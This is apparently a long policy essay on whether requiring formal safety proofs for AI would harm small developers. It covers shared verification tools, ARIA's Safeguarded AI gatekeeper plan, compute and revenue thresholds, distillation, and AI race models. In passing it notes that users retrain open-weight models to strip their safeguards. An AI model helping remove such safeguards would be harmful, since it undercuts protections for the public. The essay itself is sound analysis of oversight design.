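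A stronger version of this idea appears in software engineering. In the essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), de Moura calls each verified open-source component "a permanent public good". Nobody can withdraw its guarantees, it doesn't depend on a company's business decisions, and anyone can replace the code while keeping the specification. De Moura wants to rebuild the basic layers of software this way, starting with cryptography and moving on to compression, databases and compilers.

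Reuse works because proofs can be combined in a way that tests can't. Two components may each pass their own tests and still fail together because one breaks an assumption the other makes. Dafny checks a single program piece by piece, and the same approach works between developers. The maker of a messaging program can rely on the specification of someone else's verified encryption library and prove only the new part. De Moura says whoever builds on such components will "inherit the proofs". Small firms benefit most, since they write the smallest share of the software they sell.

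"Permanent" is too strong, since the Lean bug of July 2026 shows that somebody has to keep maintaining the tools. But the economic argument still holds, because a specification is just as useful after another developer has used it.

Shared verification infrastructure means openly available specifications, world models, proof libraries and tools that many developers reuse. It can keep compliance cheap only if proving the properties that products have in common makes up most of the cost, the regulator accepts proofs that rely on components built by others, and the entrant's product satisfies the assumptions behind those components. A standard world model is least likely to fit unusual products, whose developers are often entrants.

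### What sharing does to a small developer's bill

If N developers equally split the compliance costs they can share, S, and each must still spend m on its own product, each pays S/N + m.

The table applies this to the $50 million annual bill and assumes that developers could share $40 million of it, which is also an invented figure. The other $10 million covers each developer's own proofs, reviews and models of particular customers' premises.

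| Who pays the $40 million | Each developer's bill | Share of $100 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | $50 million | 50% | 0.25% |
| Four developers together | $20 million | 20% | 0.10% |
| Ten developers together | $14 million | 14% | 0.07% |
| The public | $10 million | 10% | 0.05% |

Public funding cuts the small developer's burden from 50% of revenue to 10%. In every row, however, the small developer's burden is 200 times the large developer's, because the large developer has 200 times the revenue. Any charge that is the same for both firms will produce this ratio, so sharing lowers the burden without making it more even.

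Whether a firm survives depends mostly on the level of its compliance costs. The small developer with a 10% profit margin, which lost $40 million under the original compliance bill, would now break even. A firm willing to spend 2% of its revenue on compliance would need revenue of $500 million instead of $2.5 billion. An incumbent that hopes to profit from its rivals' costs would also gain less, because the gap between the two firms' burdens shrinks from almost 50 percentage points to about 10. The ratio that critics quote and the percentages that supporters quote would both be accurate.

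If developers split the shared cost equally, each one's bill rises when another leaves. If six of the ten developers in the third row went out of business, the other four would each owe $20 million instead of $14 million, which might drive out another. Taxpayer funding would avoid this, as would a levy in proportion to revenue. The levy would also make the shared cost the same percentage of every developer's revenue, although each would still have to pay its own $10 million.

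For specialised developers, $10 million is still a large cost. In the previous section's entry model, a market where each firm had ordinary fixed costs of $5 million a year supported ten firms without the rule and about two with a $50 million compliance cost. With a $10 million compliance cost, it supports about five. To keep nine of the ten, the compliance cost could be at most 21% of the ordinary fixed cost, or about $1 million. Even if the public paid all the costs that can be shared, each developer's own compliance cost would have to fall by another nine tenths.

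### Letting AI find the proofs

The third claim, which the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made in December 2025, addresses that remaining cost. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that formal verification is rare because, for most software, bugs are expected to cost less than proving their absence. His example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose proof took about half a person-day per line of code. He guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Developers have had little reason to pay them, since users bear most of the cost of bugs.

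AI changes the comparison by making the proof cheap. Language models often produce nonsense, but this does little harm here because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann acknowledges that a human expert still had to guide the process when he wrote, but he expected full automation within a few years. He also expected the difficulty to move to writing the specification. That takes expertise and careful thought, but he considers it far easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand.

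Events since then have mostly supported his view. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's Claude model has proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that would once have taken experts years.

De Moura goes further, arguing that cheap proofs would save developers time rather than add to their costs. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices spend years showing that their products are fit for use, and he thinks verified code could cut this to weeks. If he is right, a proof requirement might bring entrants to market sooner instead of causing the two-year delay that worries competition authorities, but only if regulators accepted the proof in place of the older procedures. De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, so he has a stake in the outcome.

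His essay includes a useful trick for writing specifications with less work. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. A person and an AI write the slow version together, then the AI writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This suits sorting, compression or accounting, where somebody can write an obviously correct version. Nobody can write a slow but obviously safe chatbot, so the trick won't help with the AI systems that most worry supporters of a proof requirement.

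Automated search would weaken several of the critics' arguments, including those that have little to do with money. If AI cut the number of specialists needed for each proof from 50 to five, the 1,000 specialists in the earlier example could serve 200 developers a year instead of 20. If the price of a proof fell from $25,000 to $250, many of the 2,000 people who modify an open-weight model could pay it. A small firm whose first search failed could also afford a second and a third, which would reduce its risk of having nothing to sell. These figures assume that a proof about a modified neural network is possible at all, which cheaper computing would not guarantee.

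Search is only one part of a developer's own cost, though. Suppose it accounts for $6 million of the $10 million, and outside review and local world models account for the other $4 million. Making search ten times cheaper would cut the total to $4.6 million, and the specialised market would support about seven firms instead of five. Even if search were free, the remaining $4 million would be well above the $1 million at which the market could keep nine firms.

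So the third claim requires AI that is good at proofs about AI systems as well as ordinary programs. It also requires review and modelling to become cheaper, perhaps because AI helps people with them, and entrants to have access to the same proof-finding systems as incumbents at a similar price. De Moura sees a version of this access problem. He argues that a vendor supplying both the AI that writes the code and the tools that verify it would have a conflict of interest, so he wants the verification platform to be open source and under no single company's control. That would not settle who controls the AI that finds the proofs.

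### The British attempt to build the shared part

The main attempt to build shared verification infrastructure for AI is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and was its first director.

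The original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The plan aimed to disprove three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that nobody would use the result. Teams would build a common language and platform, train verifiable AI systems, and use one for a task such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

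One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a less than one in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Any developer could copy that formula, but not everything needed to apply it. The developer of a grid controller would first need a definition of harm and a world model of that grid, and teams of people would have to audit both.

Dalrymple also hoped the results would create a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could prosper while using powerful AI only with such guarantees. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that the main players could then agree to take this route, provided it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. A developer that expected to lose nearly everything by complying would have no reason to join, so from the start his plan included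 keeping compliance costs low.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning part, and was about to choose a team when it changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen nobody. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the skills the programme needed, without its help. ARIA stopped after he mentioned this and its chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply do so.

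The £18 million went to the open-source tools instead. That is a large addition to the £14.2 million total that Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gives for the 2025 call, which covered the platform and its user interfaces. ARIA is in effect betting public money on the third claim. It also gave up a plan for a non-profit to develop the AI side of the work. The programme now pays for the tools and relies on whatever AI is available, and the most capable models come from the same large developers that a proof requirement might entrench.

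Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for uses in physical systems. These changes remove the programme's original route from a successful demonstration to a general proof requirement, but the tools can still lower costs for developers who adopt them voluntarily.

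Work on the tools is open source or permissively licensed by default, so anyone can reuse it with few conditions. Ammann wants the tools to let many AI agents work on very large proofs at once, and to store models, specifications and proofs in a form that other teams can search and build on. They should also handle neural networks, for which an ordinary proof may be infeasible. One approach is to train a second network to produce a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that keeps falling as the system runs. Under suitable conditions, this proves that the system settles down.

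A call for proposals issued the same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for verified security software. ARIA plans to fund three to six teams, typically of two to four people, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one week for an independent group to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. About seven cycles fit into the project, which suggests a cost of roughly £360,000 to £500,000 per component if every cycle succeeds. Split among thousands of users, that is a few hundred pounds each at most. Ammann argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the security benefits are shared in the same way, because hardening one widely used component protects thousands of systems that depend on it.

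The teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, but they still own the programs. An entrant could study a proof and reuse its specification, but might still have to buy the software or write its own version. ARIA may require a team to open its code if the team takes no steps towards deploying or selling it within a year. The suggested targets include secure remote login, browsers, proof checkers and the systems that run AI models, where a proof could show that one customer's data never reaches another. These are useful foundations for an AI developer, but none of them specifies what the AI itself may do.

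Parts of the toolkit are already available. Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, the software company that leads ARIA's work on how people and AI write and review specifications together. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, lists several releases, including hgres, a database engine that tracks where information came from, and SemType, an open registry of shared definitions. HASH's editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes running at the same time, also contributes to the toolkit. Outside the programme, slides by Tegmark present VeriLib, a verification toolkit from the Beneficial AI Foundation, alongside open-source AI tools for the same work.

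Other parts exist mainly as research. The theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the common modelling languages, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some of their projects as closed and others as active. Applicants in the autumn cybersecurity round were due to hear the outcome on 30 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still said that ARIA would announce the first-round teams in the coming months. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists how the tools will be maintained after that among its unanswered questions.

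## The case for exempting small developers by threshold

A threshold is a size, spending or capability limit below which a duty does not apply. Adding one to a proof requirement would exempt small developers, though proofs would remain as expensive as they are now. The specialised markets in which a fixed cost does the most harm would carry on as before, and only firms that could afford proofs would have to pay for them.

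### Who would have to pay, and out of what budget

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) make this argument about a milder duty, the safety case, in which a developer explains why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use and backs each claim with evidence. Regulators of nuclear power, railways and petrochemical plants often must approve one before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues concede that developers often find it cheaper to show they have followed precise rules than to make a safety case. They think the extra cost is easier to justify if the duty covers few developers and those developers can afford it. They judge both conditions likely to hold at the frontier, because building such models takes so much computing power, money and expertise, but say it is unclear how long this will last.

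Covering fewer firms also lets the regulator review each case faster and more thoroughly. Limiting the number of firms would matter even more for proofs. In the earlier example, 1,000 specialists could serve 20 developers a year. If the law covered only ten developers, there would be enough specialists, unless those ten hired far more than they needed.

Part of this argument does not carry over from safety cases to safety proofs. A safety case can rest on whatever evidence suits the system, so a developer with money can nearly always improve it. But money can't produce a proof that nobody knows how to write. Large firms can absorb the cost, which is a reason to put the duty on them, but that doesn't show that they could meet it.

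The compliance cost looks small beside what large developers spend on computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had computing capacity equal to fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, running 4 million for a year costs about $53 billion, or an average of $17.5 billion per company. The hypothetical compliance cost of $50 million would be 0.3% of that average, and even $500 million would be under 3%. The share is also shrinking, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

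The result is different when the comparison is with a single model. Laws measure models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours.

| Computing budget | Approximate cost | $50 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One large lab's computing for a year | $17.5 billion | 0.3% |
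| One training run of 10²⁶ operations | $100 million | 50% |
| One training run of 10²⁵ operations | $10 million | 500% |

The final training run is only part of a model's cost, because developers also pay for failed experiments and staff. Still, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover firms whose proof cost several times as much as the training run. Whether a proof requirement would apply only to firms that can bear it depends on where legislators set the threshold.

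Ordinary paperwork costs much less. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the quality-management system required for high-risk products under the EU AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year. Those sums would worry a five-person start-up but not a developer anywhere near the frontier. Experience with present laws is therefore weak evidence of how firms would react to costs a hundred times larger.

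### Where current laws draw the line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

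The computing test is a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be, and the revenue test is one to what its developer can pay. A start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money therefore has the lighter duties, and a rich retailer with a small model has none.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same computing threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

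*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and finds them built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A formal specification is about as prescriptive as a rule can be, so this reasoning counts against requiring proofs even from the largest firms. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and has public bodies check what they report. The state may go further. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

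The European Union's AI Act sets its computing threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act has no revenue test, so these duties also apply to a small company that trains such a model. Small companies can, however, file simplified documentation for high-risk products and pay lower assessment fees. For many violations the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, but for a small or medium-sized company it is the lower of the two. A company with €10 million in turnover would therefore face a fine of at most €300,000 instead of €15 million. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, extends much of this relief to firms with up to 749 employees.

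The European and American approaches would have very different results if the law required a safety proof. Europe's reduced fees and shorter forms make a €300,000 task cheaper, but they do little for a firm that needs a $50 million proof before it may sell anything. An American-style exemption removes the task, but a revenue threshold of $500 million is low for a cost of that size. A firm just above it would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance. Keeping the burden to 2%, the standard used in the earlier examples, would require a threshold of $2.5 billion.

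Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young company can afford. The AI start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would exempt it completely, whereas a test based on research spending would not. Legislators are unlikely to agree on such details quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments broadly agree on what rules for frontier AI should do, but that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

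### Staying small to stay exempt

If growing past a threshold brings large costs, some firms will choose to stay below it. Economists can see this "bunching" in data on company sizes, where more firms than expected sit just below a threshold and fewer sit just above it.

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu studied how American public companies stay below regulatory thresholds. Several US disclosure and governance rules apply only once a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, passes a set figure. Above $75 million, for instance, an auditor has to vouch for the company's internal financial controls. The economists estimated how many companies would have been at each size without the rules, then measured how many extra companies were below thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. A company gives something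 up to hold down its float, and how much it will give up shows what it thinks compliance would cost. From this, they estimated that the rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value.

That is a large cost, and firms act to avoid it. But the study found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies. A company can also reduce its float without shrinking its business, for example if insiders keep more of the shares.

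Many of France's labour laws begin at 50 employees, and a good number of firms hold back real growth by stopping at 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), estimated that the laws act like a 2.3% tax on labour. The economy loses partly because productive firms stay smaller than they otherwise would.

How many AI developers would stay small enough to avoid the proof depends on its cost, their profit margins and how fast they are growing. Suppose the proof is required above $500 million in revenue and costs $50 million a year, and firms earn 10% on sales. A firm at the threshold makes $50 million in profit. To make as much after paying for the proof, it needs $1 billion in revenue. A firm that expects its revenue to level off between $500 million and $1 billion would therefore make more by stopping at $500 million.

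A firm that triples its revenue every year crosses that gap in under eight months and would have little reason to avoid it. One growing at 10% a year would need more than seven years. So bunching would probably not stop the next Anthropic, but it would hold back steady, specialised companies, such as a medical software maker nearing the threshold. Setting the threshold at a level that few such companies ever reach limits the damage. Counting affiliates' revenue, as California does, prevents a firm from splitting itself in two to stay below the threshold.

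A computing limit is easier to avoid. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, a developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ can do 0.99 × 10²⁶ instead, and users would be unlikely to notice the difference. The rule would then affect training runs more than the market, which is bad for safety but does little harm to competition.

### Meeting the whole cost at once

A firm that crosses the threshold faces the full duty on the day it becomes liable. Under California's revenue test, a company whose revenue passed $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2027. A safety framework is manageable on that schedule because competent staff can write one in months. A proof might take years and might also require a different product. If provable systems are mostly conventional code, as Tegmark and Omohundro expect, a start-up that had grown by selling a neural network would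 have to replace it just as it began to threaten larger rivals.

The usual reply is to phase the duty in, which can be gentler than a sudden charge, depending on how quickly the charge rises with revenue. If a firm paid 10 cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million until it reached the full $50 million, the charge would take its entire 10% margin on that growth, and the firm would still have no reason to expand. At 5 cents per dollar, it would keep half the profit and reach the full charge at $1.5 billion in revenue.

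A firm cannot produce only part of a safety proof, so under a phased charge someone else would have to pay the rest of the cost. In practice, the charge is a subsidy of up to $50 million a year for each firm growing through the phase-in band. That is affordable if only a few firms are in the band at any time, but it requires public money, which the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary.

Phasing in the specification would be cheaper. A firm newly over the line might first have to prove one narrow property, such as that its system cannot reach equipment outside a permitted network, and then prove broader ones over several years. Before that, it might only have to provide information. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators might begin by requiring safety cases without any power to block a release, so that both they and developers could gain experience. A growing developer that had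 filed such documents for three years would have learned early which parts of its product would be hard to prove safe. This deals with most of the problem for firms that plan ahead, but it doesn't help a company whose product turns out to be impossible to prove safe. An incumbent with other products would survive that discovery more easily.

### Capability that spreads below the line

Apart from the objections about competition, a threshold may exempt dangerous systems, because a small developer can now get most of a large developer's results without repeating its work.

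One route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train smaller open-weight models from other firms. One had 32 billion parameters and beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens and the model trained on each one twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost under $2,000 at the rate assumed above. Including the model's original training, the total was roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below every threshold in force.

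Open-weight release is the other route, because once a covered developer publishes a model, thousands of exempt people can retrain it, and some will remove its safeguards. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a related point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted.

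Lawmakers have tried to extend the threshold to cover such cases. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments added the revenue test, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. DeepSeek's example would have been exempt because it cost less than a thousandth of that. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which almost no fine-tuning does. Lower limits would cover more of these models, but they would also cover the universities and hobbyists the exemption is meant to protect.

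A better reply is to require the proof for whatever could do the harm. If every DNA synthesis machine is proven to block requests for certain pathogens, it matters less whether a request came from an exempt developer's model. The makers of these machines would bear the cost, and small AI developers could stay exempt. This works only for harms that require identifiable equipment. Fraud, manipulation and attacks on unverified software need only a computer and an internet connection, so for these, exempting small developers means accepting some risk in exchange for competition.

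### Computing limits that go out of date

A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations can become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more firms can afford to cross it, so a rule meant for the largest developers reaches ordinary companies. As training methods improve, a model can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes both points, arguing that covering too many models makes rules meant for exceptional cases less targeted, while covering too few leaves out systems the rules were written for.

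David Sacks raised the first problem in October 2026, when he warned about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the prices assumed here, a 10²⁵ run costs about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If the bill contains no revenue test, his warning is sound.

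Evidence of the second problem came on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the count includes the later stages of training and calls the news bad for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

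Under California's definition, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model. Anthropic remains a large frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded that threshold, but it must publish a transparency report on release only for frontier models. A proof requirement built on the same definition would have let Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, release most of its 2026 models without a proof. An entrant could have done the same, so the rule would not have favoured incumbents, but it would have had little effect.

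Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the cost would fall from about $100 million to $11 million even if chips got no cheaper.

Nearly everyone proposes regular updating as the remedy. LawAI, a research institute, argued in comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that any threshold will become obsolete, so a law should make its definitions quick and easy to change. The European Commission can already amend its threshold without new legislation. California's law provides for an annual review, but the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make a change. However, flexible definitions expose whoever can change them to lobbying, and a start-up that was exempt when it checked last year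 may be covered this year.

LawAI also agreed with the draft that, for now, compute thresholds combined with other measures are preferable to thresholds based on the developer. That is reasonable for finding risky models. But developer-based thresholds are preferable for protecting small firms, because revenue or spending is a much better guide to who can afford a proof.

A legislator could base the threshold on a direct measure of ability instead of the amount of computing. Kaplan discusses an OpenAI proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss falls when methods improve, so a limit based on it would not become outdated the way a limit on operations does. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of what makes them useful. Kaplan lists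 other drawbacks too.

Better measurement would also expose a conflict between covering dangerous systems and exempting small developers. While only rich firms can build dangerous systems, one threshold can do both. Once a firm with $11 million can build one, the threshold must either cover that firm or exempt a dangerous system. The case for a threshold is therefore strongest now and weakens as capability gets cheaper, unless proofs get cheaper at the same pace.

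### Why heavier duties on incumbents can help entrants

An exemption could help entrants beyond saving them money. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) built a mathematical model in which safety pressure on an incumbent makes entry easier. They had reputational damage in mind. Newspapers report it when a famous company's chatbot does something offensive, but few people notice the same failure at an unknown start-up.

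In the model, each company trains a predictor on data that serves two aims, performance and safety. The aims partly conflict, so training for safety reduces performance somewhat. Each company chooses how to balance them, subject to a limit on how unsafe its predictor may be, and the incumbent's limit is stricter than the entrant's. Users go to whichever company performs better. The question is how much data an entrant needs to match the incumbent.

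In a simplified example, suppose a predictor's error is 1/√N when it learns from N data points purely for performance. An incumbent with a million points has an error of 0.001. If a safety limit adds 0.009, its error rises to 0.01, and more data can't remove the added part. An entrant free of the limit reaches 0.01 with 10,000 points, a hundredth of the incumbent's data. An entrant with a milder limit that adds 0.005 needs 40,000. If both face the same limit, the entrant needs the full million to match the incumbent.

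The paper's own, more careful model uses linear regression with many variables to derive how fast error falls with data at different dataset sizes. Its main result is likewise that, beyond a certain size, extra data helps a constrained incumbent less and less, so the entrant can catch up with far less data than the incumbent holds.

A proof requirement with a threshold would write this difference in treatment into law. The incumbent might have to replace a capable neural network with slower code that could be proved safe, while an exempt rival kept its network. Customers who cared only about performance would switch to the rival.

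This result depends on several assumptions. In the model, the entrant lacks only data, whereas real entrants also lack chips, customers and staff. The model also assumes that safety reduces performance, but a proof that attracts cautious buyers could improve it. The entrant must stay lightly regulated too, and a successful one would soon cross the threshold and lose its advantage. The entrant wins users by being less safe, so a legislator who relied on this effect would be moving customers from systems with proofs to systems without them. That defeats the purpose of the rule unless the exempt systems are harmless.

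### Recognising an exempt user inside a chip

All these thresholds depend on officials applying the law to companies. A chip that enforced Tegmark and Omohundro's rule couldn't check its owner's revenue, so it would need another way to tell an exempt laboratory from a covered developer.

A regulator could issue exempt users a signed digital permit that names certain chips and expires after a year. The chips would run unproved code only while they held a valid permit. Every student and hobbyist would then have to apply to an authority that could refuse, which would restore the discretion that a proof checker removes. Holders could also let others use their permits. A large developer might pay ten small firms to run a tenth of the work each, and the regulator would have to add up usage across holders to notice. It would have to track a lot of computing capacity. If Epoch AI is right that the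 world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, at least three quarters of that capacity was outside OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Alternatively, every chip could come with permission to run unproved code in groups of up to, say, 1,000 chips, so nobody would have to apply. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which rules out the largest training runs. They need only about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁵. Developers can also link separate groups over the internet, as the start-up Prime Intellect did in 2025 to train its model INTELLECT-2.

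Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and a handful of chips is enough for many open-weight models. Almost any computing exemption that let a university laboratory work freely would therefore also let anyone run a dangerous model with its safeguards removed. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the rule into hardware specifically to bind people who would run such models.

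## The case that fewer developers would be an acceptable price

Some people would accept a proof requirement even if shared tools and exemptions failed to keep small developers in business. Some of them argue only that safer systems are worth the loss of some competition. Others argue that having fewer developers would itself make AI safer, because developers neglect safety when they are racing many competitors.

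### A race in which precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the bolder version mathematically. In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

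Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε faces the following trade-off:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
2. With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
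3. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more rivals make a team more reckless, because it will probably lose anyway and its shortcuts can cause a disaster only if it wins. Suppose that skimping on safety can help a team as much as skill can, that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

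The answer depends on what the teams know and on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
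| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two in one case, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others. In the bottom row, the leader cuts safety only when the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

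The model assumes that there is a single prize and that only the winner's precautions matter. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. In the model, precautions never attract customers, although in practice a safety proof might. The model counts only accidents as failures, so a winner who used a perfectly safe AI to seize power would count as a success.

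The most important assumption for a proof requirement is that teams may choose their own safety level. Suppose a law forced every team to keep s at 0.9 or above. With µ and e equal to 1, every team would choose the minimum, and the chance of disaster would be 10% whether there were two teams or five. So removing competitors adds no safety if proofs work. If they don't, a government that wants fewer developers could limit their number and spare everyone the cost of the proofs. The bolder argument holds only for dangers that the specification leaves out, because developers would still sacrifice safety on those to win the race.

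### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

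*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares that approach with others. For illustration, it assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With two labs the chance falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. Holding all three labs to the same limit on the share of computing power they devote to making their models more capable would cut the chance to 6%, with all three still in business. That limit is close to a halt, though, because it lowers the share from 50% to 0.06% and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69.

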